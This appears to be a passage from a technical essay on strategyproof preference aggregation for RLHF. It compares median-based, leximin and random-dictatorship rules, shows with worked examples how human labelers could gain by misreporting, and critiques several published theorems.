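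No strategyproof rule can improve on 1.5 either. With ideals at 0 and 1, at least one labeler must expect the outcome to be 0.5 or more from their ideal. Suppose it is the labeler at 1. If that labeler reported 2 instead, the outcome's expected distance from 1 would still have to be at least 0.5, or the labeler would gain by lying. For two labelers who really are at 0 and 2, the largest distance is 1 plus the outcome's distance from the midpoint, 1. Its expected value is therefore at least 1.5, whereas choosing the midpoint would make it 1.

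The difficulty remains when people already have one fixed option. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games Under a Prelocated Facility* (2026) adds a new facility to one already in place and again finds that a truthful mechanism without randomness can guarantee, at best, a maximum cost within a factor of 2 of the optimum. For truthful mechanisms that use randomness, it proves a lower bound close to 1.5 on this factor.

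### The cost between the average and the worst-off

These proofs also cover objectives between the two. Suppose two groups have ideals that are 1 apart and weights that may differ from one half by up to r, so that the developer again minimizes the mean loss plus r times the gap. The mean loss is 0.5 anywhere between the ideals. The gap is 0 at the midpoint and 1 at either ideal, so the objective is 0.5 at the midpoint and 0.5 + r at either ideal. By the argument above, a strategyproof rule without chance must select one group's ideal in some cases, so its worst-case factor is 1 + 2r. Procaccia and Tennenholtz's lottery selects an ideal only half the time, which reduces the factor to 1 + r.

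| r | Range of each group's weight | Best factor without chance | Best factor with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

So in this example, hedging over a wider range of weights makes guaranteed truthfulness steadily more expensive. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) finds a similar pattern with any number of people. It raises each distance to a power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root, so a higher p puts more emphasis on those who are furthest away. Without chance, the best factor is

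$$2^{\,1-1/p}$$

which is 1 for total distance, about 1.41 at p = 2, about 1.68 at p = 4, and approaches 2 as p grows. The median achieves it at every p.

The result at p = 2 is also a reason for caution about the first row of the table. When losses are squared distances, as in the earlier caution example, guaranteeing truthfulness can increase the loss even under the average objective. Under a deterministic strategyproof rule, the total loss can be twice the minimum, and the largest loss can be four times the minimum.

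The factors for rules with chance depend on whether the developer measures inequality before or after the draw. Procaccia and Tennenholtz measure the largest distance after the draw, which makes sense if the developer draws once and everyone lives with the result. A language model can draw again for every response, and the worst-off objective defined earlier uses each labeler's expected loss. Under that objective, a developer can select the lowest or the highest ideal with equal probability. Everyone between the two then expects a distance of half the full range, which is the lowest possible maximum, and nobody can gain by lying. Guaranteeing truthfulness therefore doesn't reduce welfare under the worst-off objective, as long as losses are plain distances. With squared losses, the swings between extremes hurt people who would have accepted a compromise, and the largest expected loss is twice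 what the midpoint would give.

### When the average objective costs more

If the developer offers two versions of the model and each person uses the one closer to their ideal, setting the versions at the lowest and highest reported ideals is strategyproof. Procaccia and Tennenholtz show that the largest distance between a person's ideal and the version they use is then at most twice the minimum possible. They also give a randomized rule that lowers this factor to 5/3.

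The total distance can be much further from its minimum than the largest distance is. Suppose one person has an ideal of 0, another has an ideal of 1, and 99 people have an ideal of 0.4. Versions at 0 and 1 leave each of the 99 people 0.4 from their ideal, for a total of 39.6. Versions at 0.4 and 1 would leave only the person at 0 away from their ideal, for a total of 0.4, so the first total is 99 times the minimum. The largest distance with versions at 0 and 1 is 0.4, only twice its minimum of 0.2. Pinyan Lu and colleagues proved in 2010 that, for total distance, the factor must grow in proportion to the number of people under any strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance.

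Protecting the worst-off therefore doesn't always mean that guaranteeing truthfulness sacrifices more welfare. Total distance is the easier objective with one version but the harder one with two. Minimising it requires knowing where most people are, and with two versions people can distort how the developer divides them between the versions.

### Approving or disapproving

Suppose each labeler approves some responses and disapproves of the rest, and a labeler's utility is the probability of getting an approved response. The average objective with equal weights then selects the response that the most labelers approve. This is strategyproof, because a labeler can't increase the chance of getting a response they like by withdrawing approval from one they like or approving one they dislike. But a labeler who disapproves of the selected response gets zero utility.

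In the table, labelers 1 to 5 each approve one or two of the responses A, B, C and D. The developer maximizes the lowest utility, then the next-lowest, and so on, a rule economists call leximin. With truthful reports, the policy picks A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. If labeler 5 claims to approve B and D, the policy picks A and B half the time each.

| Labeler | Truly approves | Utility if all are truthful | Utility after labeler 5's lie |
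|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | A, D | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | B, C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | A, B | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Labeler 5 stops admitting that it likes A, so the developer gives more of B to compensate. Labeler 5 still enjoys A and now always gets a response it likes.

Rules other than leximin have this problem too. *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2023) uses a pair of cases like this one to show that labelers can sometimes gain by misreporting under every rule that gives each labeler positive utility, treats all labelers and responses alike, and is efficient. A rule is efficient if no other policy would make someone better off and nobody worse off.

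With truthful reports, swapping B and C gives the same set of approvals, so both must have the same probability. That probability must be positive, or labeler 4 would get nothing, so labeler 5 sometimes gets C, which it dislikes. After the lie, swapping C and D gives the same set of approvals, so C and D must have the same probability. If that probability were positive, moving C's probability to A and D's to B would help labeler 3 and leave the other four labelers exactly as well off, by their reports, so the policy wouldn't be efficient. The policy must therefore use only A and B, the two responses labeler 5 likes, which means the lie works under any such rule.

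Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin and Richard Stong had proved a more limited version in 2005, which needed at least 17 options and a stronger fairness guarantee that each of n people gets a utility of at least 1/n. They conjectured that even guaranteeing each person some positive utility was incompatible with efficiency and strategyproofness. Brandt, Brandl and colleagues (2021) confirmed this for six or more people and four or more options, without requiring the rule to treat people or options alike. They used a computer to find the proof, which goes through 386 sets of approvals.

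A developer can have any two of efficiency, strategyproofness and guaranteed positive utility. The average objective doesn't guarantee positive utility, leximin isn't strategyproof, and the conditional utilitarian rule isn't efficient. The conditional utilitarian rule gives each labeler an equal share of the total probability and assigns it to whichever of the labeler's approved responses has the most approvals overall.

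The loss of efficiency may be small. If labeler 5 truly approved B and D, the conditional utilitarian rule would pick A 60% of the time, B 20%, and C and D 10% each. Picking A 70% of the time and B 30% would give labeler 3 an extra 0.1 and leave everyone else as well off, but average utility would rise only from 0.52 to 0.54. *Fair mixing* (2017) finds that the rule's inefficiency is low when there are few participants, both in the worst case and on average in simulations. Under the impossibility theorem, no rule can fully satisfy all three properties, but a developer who accepts a little inefficiency can still have truthful reports and some protection for everyone.

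### Why equalizing can be truthful when people receive separate shares

For some problems, an equalizing rule is fully truthful. Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed this in 2004 for matching people with things that each person finds either acceptable or unacceptable. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues obtain a similar result for goods that people either want or don't. Their rule maximizes the product of people's utilities, which for such preferences makes the utilities as equal as possible. It is efficient and fair, and no coalition can gain by lying.

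For example, suppose a developer has one day of work from each of two specialists, X and Y, to divide among three groups of users. Group 1 can use either specialist, while groups 2 and 3 can use only X. The equalizing rule gives group 1 all of Y's day and splits X's day between the other two. If group 1 falsely claims that it can't use Y, each group gets a third of X's day. The false claim makes group 1 look worse off, but it also cuts the group's useful time from one day to a third of a day.

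If group 1 claims not to want Y, it loses the time given to Y. Labeler 5 could claim not to want A and still get it, because the policy was the same for everyone and kept producing A. *Fair mixing* uses this difference to define a weaker form of strategyproofness, in which people can't use any outcome they claim to dislike. Leximin satisfies this weaker form. If the developer never showed A to labeler 5 after that claim, labeler 5 would get B half the time and nothing otherwise, so its utility would be 0.5 instead of the 0.75 it gets by reporting honestly.

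A developer who personalizes responses could do this by taking each user's stated dislikes at face value. It wouldn't work for shared rules, which benefit people whether or not they say they support them.

Separate shares are not enough, since the results above also rely on people either wanting something or not. *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents* (2026) proves that when two people divide something whose parts they value differently, such as a piece of land, no strategyproof rule can always be efficient and leave neither person preferring the other's share. *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* (2025) examines the division of a single uniform good. Strategyproof, efficient and reasonably fair rules exist if each person has an ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it.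 If people can have more general preferences, no rule can have all three properties.

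## Taking the median of labelers' estimated preferences

When the policy is a single number and each labeler has an ideal value for it, choosing the median of those values is strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt this to RLHF, where labelers care about many features of a response and the developer has to estimate from their choices how much they care about each one.

Suppose five labelers report that a formal tone is worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 to them. The mean is 0.52 and the median is 0.5. If the labeler who values it most reports 5 instead of 0.9, the mean rises to 1.34 but the median stays at 0.5. That labeler can move the median only by reporting less than 0.5, which lowers it. The middle labeler has slightly more influence, and could raise the median to 0.6 by reporting 5. Whether this helps the middle labeler depends on how training uses the median.

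### How the method works

Kleine Buening and colleagues call their method Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). As in their counterexamples, a labeler's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the weights are the labeler's parameters. Here there are d features. The method has four steps.

1. For each labeler separately, the developer finds the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely under the Bradley-Terry model.
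2. The developer draws a confidence set around each estimate, large enough that all k sets very probably contain the parameters behind the labelers' reports.
3. The developer picks one set of parameters from each confidence set and takes the median for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible pick gives a set of medians, $\mathscr{C}$.
4. The developer scores each policy by its lowest welfare over that set and chooses the policy with the highest score.

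If $z_\pi$ stands for the average features of the responses that policy π produces, the last step is

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\theta \in \mathscr{C}}\ \theta \cdot z_\pi$$

In the example, suppose each estimate could be wrong by up to 0.1 either way. The median could then be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. All these values are positive, so training makes the tone as formal as possible, which is 1 on a scale from −1 (very casual) to 1 (very formal). If each estimate could be wrong by up to 0.55, the median could be anything from −0.05 to 1.05. Either extreme of tone might then reduce welfare, so a neutral tone of 0 has the best worst case.

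The minimum in this formula guards against a different error from the minimum in the robust objective. The robust objective hedges over how much each group should count, which more comparisons can't settle. Pessimism here hedges over what the labelers reported, and the confidence sets shrink to single points as the data grows. Once they have, nothing in the method protects the worst-off, and nobody gains influence by appearing badly served.

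### Setting each feature independently

For this method, Kleine Buening and colleagues need to assume that the values of $z_\pi$ that policies can achieve form a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension for each feature. This strong assumption means that the developer can set any feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others.

With a box and exactly known parameters, training sets a feature to its maximum if the median parameter is positive and to its minimum if it is negative, regardless of the median's size. With an odd number of labelers who all care about the feature, the median has the sign that most of them report, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

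Labelers therefore can't gain by misreporting their preferences. A labeler who wants more of a feature either gets the maximum already or faces a negative median. If the median is negative, reporting a larger positive number leaves it unchanged, and reporting a negative number can't make it positive. Since the features don't affect each other, no combination of false parameters helps either. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a complementary result for ordinary RLHF. If labelers always pick the response they prefer, so that they can misreport only the direction of a preference, training converges to a strategyproof voting rule that treats each issue separately.

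The box is also why the 1/k bound on strategyproof methods doesn't apply. The proof of that bound gave every response its own feature, so the average features were the probabilities of the responses. Probabilities add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others.

Whether real features form a box depends on what they describe. A model can be formal on legal questions and playful in children's stories because these are different prompts, but it can't easily be both brief and thorough in the same answer. When features compete, the sizes of the medians matter and labelers can manipulate them.

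For example, suppose a policy's two features can take any values whose squares add up to at most 1. Labeler 1's parameters are (1, 3), labeler 2's are (0, 1) and labeler 3's are (2, 1). The medians are (1, 1), so training sets both features to about 0.71, and labeler 1 gets 2.83. If labeler 1 instead reports (1/3, 3), the medians become (1/3, 1) and training sets the features to about 0.32 and 0.95. Labeler 1 then gets 3.16, the most it could get from any policy.

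The usual penalty for departing from the base model, which the method above omits, causes similar trouble. Suppose the tone example has two responses, one formal and one casual, and the base model produces them equally often. At β = 1, a median gap of 0.5 makes the trained policy formal 62% of the time. The middle labeler can report a gap of 5, which raises the median to 0.6 and makes the policy formal 65% of the time. The median still limits the damage, because the middle labeler can't push it past the next labeler's report.

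### What estimation error adds

Even with a box, labelers can gain slightly from lying when the developer sees only their choices. A labeler who prefers A to B by a utility gap of 0.15 picks A in about 54% of comparisons. After 100 comparisons, B is ahead about 23% of the time, counting ties as half. If this labeler's estimate decides the outcome, the labeler loses an average of about 0.23 × 0.15 = 0.034 in utility by reporting honestly instead of pretending to like A much more. A larger gap would make this error rarer and a smaller one would make it matter less, so 0.034 is about the most anyone can lose by being honest. With 400 comparisons, the maximum is 0.017.

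Pessimism gives labelers a second reason to exaggerate. In the tone example with errors of up to 0.55, the policy was neutral because the median could be as low as −0.05. If the labeler at 0.5 reports 5, the lowest possible median rises to 0.05. Training then makes the tone as formal as possible, and that labeler's true utility rises from 0 to 0.5.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 limits such gains. With probability at least 1 − δ, labeler i can gain at most

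$$\text{const} \cdot \kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \kappa_i = \max_\pi \lVert z_\pi \rVert_{\Sigma_i^{-1}}$$

where n is the number of comparisons per labeler. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. Adding labelers raises it only through the logarithm.

The coefficient $\kappa_i$ measures how well labeler i's comparisons cover everything a policy might do, with higher values meaning worse coverage. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ records how much the features differed between the two responses in each comparison. With ten features that range from −1 to 1 and vary independently in the comparisons, $\kappa_i$ is about 3.2 if the mean squared difference is 1 for every feature. If it is only 0.01 for one of them, $\kappa_i$ rises to 10.4, because the developer has barely tested what the labeler thinks of that feature. The labeler can't affect $\kappa_i$, because it depends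 only on the responses the developer showed.

The guarantees for this method require data with good coverage of all policies, whereas those for ordinary RLHF require it only for the best policy. The data has to cover them all because a lie by one labeler, combined with whatever the others report, could lead to any policy.

The constant in the theorem can be large because it contains the factor $2 + e^{U} + e^{-U}$, where U is the largest utility any response could have. This factor is about 5 when U is 1 and about 150 when U is 5. It grows because people with strong preferences choose so consistently that it is hard to infer from their choices how strong those preferences are. To keep the same guarantee at U = 5 as at U = 1, the developer would need almost 900 times as many comparisons from each labeler.

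The proof also appears to have a gap. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that a labeler whose parameters the developer knows exactly can't gain by lying, even if everyone else's are uncertain. They treat each feature separately, which works if the uncertainty about each feature doesn't depend on the values of the others. But their confidence sets are ellipsoids, which can allow that dependence.

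Suppose two features each range from −1 to 1, and the developer knows that labeler 1's parameters are (0.5, 0.1) and labeler 3's are (10, −10). Labeler 2's comparisons show that its two parameters add up to 0.2 but not what each one is, so the first could be anything from −0.8 to 1. The method sets the features to 1 and 0, which gives labeler 1 a utility of 0.5. If labeler 1 instead reports (0.05, 0.1), the method sets both features to 1 and labeler 1 gets 0.6. Understating the first parameter lets labeler 2's parameter become the median for feature 1. Then, whenever feature 2 is unpopular, feature 1 is popular enough to make up for it, so the developer is willing to maximize both.

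Theorem 4.1 should rule out this gain, since the limit it sets depends only on what the developer knows about labeler 1. A developer could avoid the problem by using a separate interval for each feature, though this would mean more caution.

### What the welfare theorem promises

Theorem 4.2 compares the resulting policy with the best one under the average objective. If everyone is truthful, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss in average welfare is at most

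$$\text{const}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; \text{const}\cdot k\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i \lVert z_{\pi^*}\rVert_{\Sigma_i^{-1}}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The first term is the cost of using a median in place of a mean, which is supposed to vanish as labelers are added. The second is the cost of estimating parameters from choices, and it needs coverage of the best policy only.

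Adding labelers reduces the first term but increases the second. Ignoring logarithms, going from 10 labelers to 40 halves the first term and quadruples the second. To keep the second term unchanged, each labeler would have to answer 16 times as many comparisons, for a total of 64 times as many.

This requirement may be an artefact of the proof. The factor k arises because Kleine Buening and colleagues replace the true parameters with estimates one labeler at a time and add up the effects. But with a single feature, if every estimate is within 0.1 of the true value, the median of the estimates is within 0.1 of the true median, no matter how many labelers there are.

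When there is only one labeler, the first term disappears and the bound matches existing bounds for RLHF. It also disappears if all labelers have the same parameters, since the median then equals the mean. With enough data, the theorem implies an approximation ratio close to 1 for a large and varied population. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove similar results for tasks that take several steps.

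### When the median and the mean disagree

The promise about the first term fails for a simple population. Suppose three labelers have a parameter of +0.1 for some feature and two have −1. The median is +0.1 and the mean is −0.34, so the median method maximizes the feature, although minimizing it would give the highest average utility. The table shows the true utilities when the feature ranges from −1 to 1.

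| Feature set to | Chosen by | Average utility | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Median method | −0.34 | −1.00 |
| 0 | Worst-off objective | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −1 | Average objective | 0.34 | −0.10 |

The median method gives the worst result in both columns. Its loss in average welfare, compared with the best policy, is 0.68.

Adding more labelers doesn't prevent the mistake. With 3,000 people at +0.1 and 2,000 at −1, the mean and the median are the same as before. If the developer draws labelers at random from this population, a larger sample makes the mistake more likely. The median is positive 68% of the time with 5 labelers and 98% of the time with 101.

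Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on Lemma A.2, which states that the median of the parameters approaches their mean as labelers are added. The lemma assumes independent draws from a sub-Gaussian distribution, where extreme values are rare. This population qualifies because its parameters all lie between −1 and 0.1. The median exceeds the mean by some amount only if at least half of the labelers are that far above the mean. The proof wrongly assumes that this always becomes less likely as labelers are added, which is true only if less than half of the population is that far above the mean. Here 60% of the population is 0.44 above it.

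The lemma needs a further condition, that the population's mean and median agree on every feature. A symmetric distribution of preferences would be enough. Without this condition, the bound in Theorem 4.2 needs a third term for the distance between the population's mean and median, and more data doesn't reduce that term. The policy goes wrong only on features where the mean and the median have opposite signs. This can happen whenever a minority cares intensely about something that the majority mildly prefers the other way, and protecting such minorities is the usual reason for a worst-off objective.

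In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, Kleine Buening and colleagues mention coverage assumptions but not symmetry or experiments. Their preprint contains only proofs. No published study appears to have tried the method on human labelers.

In Proposition 4.3, Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the welfare guarantee to labelers who exaggerate. They reason that a sensible labeler never reverses the sign of a parameter and that exaggerating its size can only help the developer get the sign right. But exaggeration lowers average welfare in the skewed population. Suppose each estimate could be wrong by up to 0.15. If everyone is truthful, the median could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.25, so the policy stays neutral and average welfare is 0. If the three labelers at +0.1 report +2, training maximizes the feature and average welfare falls to −0.34.

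With several features, the median method can make everybody worse off. Suppose three labelers each value a different feature at 1 and the other two at −0.01. Every feature then has one supporter and two mild opponents, so all three medians are −0.01 and training minimizes all three features. Each labeler gets −0.98, whereas maximizing all three would have given each of them 0.98. No labeler can save the feature they value by lying alone, because the other two labelers' reports keep its median at −0.01.

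### Other medians and other ways of averaging

A developer can make the median more cautious by adding fixed reports of its own. Hervé Moulin studied such generalized medians in 1980, and on a single scale they resist coalitions as the plain median does. In the population above, adding two reports of 0 to the five real ones makes the median 0, so the feature stays neutral and nobody is harmed. Labelers whose parameters the developer knows exactly still can't gain by lying. But the same two reports would block a change that three labelers value at +1 and two dislike at −0.1, which would have raised average welfare by 0.56. The developer has to choose the fixed reports before knowing which kind of population it faces.

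Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016) study people who each want an estimate of the population mean to be close to their own value, and show that even in symmetric populations, other truthful estimators are more accurate than the plain median. If people's values follow a bell curve and the sample is large, the median needs about 57% more people than the mean to be equally accurate.

Another option is to consider all the features together by taking the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's parameters. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi et al., 2021) compares it with the feature-by-feature median. The geometric median is always a weighted average of the reports (it lies in their convex hull), but the feature-by-feature median may not be. For three labelers at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the feature-by-feature median is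 (0, 0, 0), as if nobody wanted any of the features, while the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). In the case where everybody lost, the geometric median is about 0.33 for every feature, so training would maximize all three and everybody would gain.

The feature-by-feature median discourages lies better than the geometric median, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose three labelers have parameters (2, 1.7), (−1, −0.3) and (1, −0.3), and the two features range from −1 to 1. The geometric median is about (0.96, −0.24), so training maximizes the first feature and minimizes the second, which gives labeler 1 a utility of 0.3. If labeler 1 reports (0.5, 1.7), the geometric median moves to about (0.30, 0.24), so training maximizes both features and labeler 1's utility rises to 3.7. Labeler 1 gains by understating their preference for the first feature, which training would maximize anyway,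 because this pulls the geometric median toward the second. The same lie wouldn't work with the feature-by-feature median, which is negative for the second feature whatever labeler 1 reports. Here the lie also raises average welfare, because labeler 1 cares about the second feature much more than the others do.

An aggregation rule that resists bad data doesn't guarantee that labelers will report truthfully. Pan and Verkhovsky use the geometric median to combine scores from a panel of language models that judge other models' answers. They show that if the scores are averaged instead, one consistently biased judge can distort the result without limit, however large the panel is. The geometric median has a breakdown point of one half, the highest possible, so faulty judges can't move it arbitrarily far unless they make up at least half of the panel. Their model covers faulty judges, not judges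 with a stake in the result. In the example, Labeler 1's lie moved the geometric median by less than 1, which was enough to reverse a feature.

Two other papers study truthful aggregation. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (2026) studies a related problem, fitting a line to data supplied by people who care about the fit. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers workers who give feedback over many rounds, and combines their reports with weights instead of a median. It counts a mechanism as truthful if honesty brings a worker more influence or payment in total across the rounds, and as efficient if the average loss per round shrinks to zero.

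Rewarding honesty with future influence works only if labelers expect to return and the platform can tell who has been honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an earlier such mechanism, by Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan, which shifts weight toward whichever labeler proves most accurate over time. That suits tasks with a right answer, but labelers who disagree because they want different things may all be reporting accurately, and shifting weight toward one of them would deprive the rest of influence.

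## Counting votes without intensities, and choosing a participant at random

At its best, the median method amounts to a majority vote on each feature, but it loses its guarantee when features compete. In a paper that first appeared in August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this problem by having people vote on choices between responses instead of on features. Both they and Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, but only Kleine Buening and colleagues address the problem of estimating those weights from noisy choices.

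### A model's impact

Suppose a deployed model repeatedly has to choose between two candidate responses. Call each such choice a query, z, and let $\alpha_z$ be the features of the first response minus those of the second. If person n's weights are $\theta_n$, the first response is worth $\alpha_z \cdot \theta_n$ more to them than the second. Let $p_z$ be the probability that the model picks the first response. Compared with picking at random, person n's welfare is then the average over queries of $(p_z - \tfrac12)\,\alpha_z \cdot \theta_n$. Since $\theta_n$ is the same for every query, it comes out of the average:

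$$U_n = \theta_n \cdot \psi, \qquad \psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[(p_z - \tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\big]$$

The vector ψ is the model's *impact*. It has one entry per feature and is the same for everyone.

For example, suppose the two features are formality and length, and the model faces two queries equally often. For the first query, the first response is one unit more formal than the second, so $\alpha = (1, 0)$. For the second query, the first response is one unit more formal and one unit longer, so $\alpha = (1, 1)$. A model that picks the first response 80% of the time for the first query and 40% for the second has an impact of (0.10, −0.05), meaning its answers are slightly more formal and slightly shorter than random ones. Someone who values formality at 2 and length at −1 gets 2 × 0.10 + (−1) × (−0.05) = 0.25.

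Welfare is linear in the impact, so mixing two models half and half gives everyone the average of what each would give them. It isn't linear in the model's parameters, because doubling them makes the model's choices more consistent by an amount that varies by query.

The median method's guarantee requires the possible impacts to form a box, but in this example they form a parallelogram, because every query that changes length also changes formality. Here the developer can instead rely on the probabilities $p_z$, which always form a box because a rule can set the answer to each query independently of the others.

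### Menus that other people write

Under the menu test described earlier, a method is strategyproof exactly when honest people always get their favourite outcome from their own menus. To see why, suppose a person's menu depends only on other people's reports and the method gives them their favourite item when they report honestly. A lie can then only get them a different item from the same menu, which they like no better. Conversely, for any strategyproof method, let a person's menu be everything they could obtain by varying their report. This menu depends only on other people's reports, and honesty gets the person the best item on it, because otherwise they could do better by lying.

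The test doesn't show how to build such a method, because the same model has to be everybody's favourite from their own menu. Economists still have no explicit description of all strategyproof methods, even for lotteries over a finite list of options. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore look for particular families of methods that pass the test.

In the first family, each person votes for the response they prefer in each query, and a rule turns the votes into a probability. The rule must never lower a response's probability when someone switches their vote to it, and must follow a unanimous vote. Majority voting meets both conditions, as does setting a response's probability equal to its share of the votes.

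Suppose five people vote between A and B, and three of the first four choose A. Under majority rule, A wins however the fifth person votes. If the model instead matches the vote shares, it chooses A with probability 80% if the fifth person votes for A and 60% if they vote for B. Under either rule, someone who prefers A can do no better than vote for it, however strong their preference. Their welfare is an average over queries, and their report affects each query only through their vote on it, so voting honestly on every query gives them the highest welfare they can reach, and exaggerating the strength of their preferences has no effect.

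People can't vote on every query a model will receive, so a developer would have to fit each person's weights to a sample of comparisons and use them to predict that person's votes. Estimation error would then bring back the small incentive to exaggerate found with the median method.

### A random dictatorship inside a single model

Random dictatorship belongs to the same family. Usually, the developer picks one person with fixed probabilities and deploys that person's ideal model. Picking a new person for every query gives each participant the same expected welfare as picking once, and this version matches vote shares. When preferences are unrestricted, Gibbard's theorem leaves few strategyproof alternatives to random dictatorship. When utilities are restricted to weighted sums of features, other rules are also strategyproof, including majority voting on queries.

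Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single set of parameters can implement a random dictatorship, so there is no need to train one model per person and draw among them. This works because every impact in the interior of the set of possible impacts corresponds to exactly one set of parameters (ignoring parameters that affect no query).

Suppose three of five people vote for the first response in the formality query, and one of five votes for the first response in the other query. A model that weights formality at 0.41 and length at −1.79 matches these votes, picking the first response 60% and 20% of the time. When there are more queries than features, the model can't match every vote but can still match the impact. For example, suppose there is one feature, 60% of people want more of it, and the responses differ by 1 unit in one query and 2 units in another, equally common query. The matching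 model picks the response with more of the feature 56% of the time in the first query and 62% in the second. Everyone still gets the same result in expectation as they would from the lottery.

Unanimity can put the target on the edge of the possible set. If everyone agrees on every query, the model would have to choose with certainty, which requires infinitely large parameters. Large enough finite parameters can get as close to this as the developer likes.

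The selection probabilities must not depend on the reports. In the first version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues also required the developer to announce the probabilities in advance. They were right to drop this requirement in the later version, because honesty is a person's best policy under any fixed probabilities, even if they don't know what those are.

### What each person is guaranteed

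Kleine Buening and colleagues' ceiling says that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best average welfare. If no utility is negative, picking one of the k labelers uniformly at random achieves exactly that. Write $M_i$ for the most that labeler i could get from any policy and $\pi^*$ for the policy with the best average. Labeler i is the dictator with probability 1/k and then gets $M_i$; otherwise they get at least 0. So

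$$\frac1k\sum_i \mathbb{E}[u_i] \ \ge\ \frac1k\sum_i \frac{M_i}{k} \ \ge\ \frac1k\cdot\frac1k\sum_i u_i(\pi^*)$$

The right-hand side is 1/k of the best average. A fixed dictator doesn't guarantee this much unless the developer rescales the reports, because the dictator might gain almost nothing from any response.

By the same argument, each individual labeler expects at least 1/k of their own maximum, so the worst-off labeler gets at least 1/k of what the worst-off objective would have secured.

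Wojtowicz and colleagues' Proposition 3 seems to contradict this, because it states that average welfare under a random dictatorship can fall below any positive fraction of the best average welfare, whatever the selection probabilities. The results differ because they measure welfare relative to random choice, so it can be negative.

An invented example with five labelers and one query shows both results. Labeler 1 gains 5 over random choice if the model always picks A and loses 5 if it always picks B. The other four each lose 1 from A and gain 1 from B. The last column shifts each labeler's utilities so that their worst outcome is zero, which makes all utilities non-negative.

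| Policy | Labeler 1 | Each of the others | Average | Average, counted from worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (average objective) | 5 | −1 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Even mix (worst-off objective) | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| 20% A, 80% B (random dictatorship) | −3 | 0.6 | −0.12 | 1.68 |
| Always B (majority vote) | −5 | 1 | −0.20 | 1.60 |

Random dictatorship lowers average welfare by 0.32 in every column. It keeps 84% of the best average if welfare is measured from the worst outcomes, but if welfare is measured from random choice, the loss exceeds the entire possible gain of 0.20, so people end up worse off on average than under random choice. Both ratios are correct, but a developer who quotes one should state its baseline.

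The individual guarantee also looks weaker from the second zero. If $H_n$ is the most person n could gain over random choice, reversing all the model's choices would cost them the same amount. A guarantee of 1/k of the distance from worst to best then becomes

$$U_n \ \ge\ \left(\frac{2}{k} - 1\right) H_n$$

With two people, neither can end up worse off than under random choice. With five, a person can lose 60% of $H_n$, as labeler 1 does. With 1,000, the guarantee permits 99.8% of the greatest possible loss, so it gives almost no protection to somebody whose interests everyone else opposes. The worst-off objective with this zero never leaves anyone below random choice, but people can manipulate it.

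As with the median method, the loss arises when a few people care a great deal about something that most people mildly dislike. Wojtowicz and colleagues also bound the loss by the average distance of people's weights from the population mean, so a random dictatorship causes little loss when people want similar things to a similar degree.

### Is ordinary RLHF a truthful vote?

Most developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model instead of using any of these rules. Three papers seem to disagree about whether people can manipulate the result.

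*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that pooling people's preferences ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one. The paper gives the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US scheme for low-income students. Because the Borda count records which response each person prefers but not by how much, training makes the assistant mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as voters do in Borda elections.

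Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing RLHF methods are manipulable, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove in their Corollary 1 that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof when people always choose the response they prefer.

The results of Siththaranjan and colleagues and of Wojtowicz and colleagues come from the same property of the fitted model. Training on pooled comparisons adjusts the scores until, for each feature, the total across the model's expected choices matches the total across the recorded ones. If every response has its own feature and all pairs are equally common, each total is the number of comparisons that response wins, which is its Borda count. The model therefore has the same impact as one that answers each query by picking a random labeler and copying their choice. Whether that makes honesty the best policy depends on how the trained model uses the scores.

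Suppose 60% of labelers rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, A, C. Everyone always picks the response they prefer. A wins 80% of its comparisons on average and B wins 70%, so A scores highest. The minority's utility is 3 for B, 2 for A and 0 for C. If the minority pretends to rank them B, C, A, then A's average falls to 60% and B comes first. The table gives the minority's true utility for four kinds of trained model.

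| What the trained model does | Minority truthful | Minority ranks A last |
|---|---|---|
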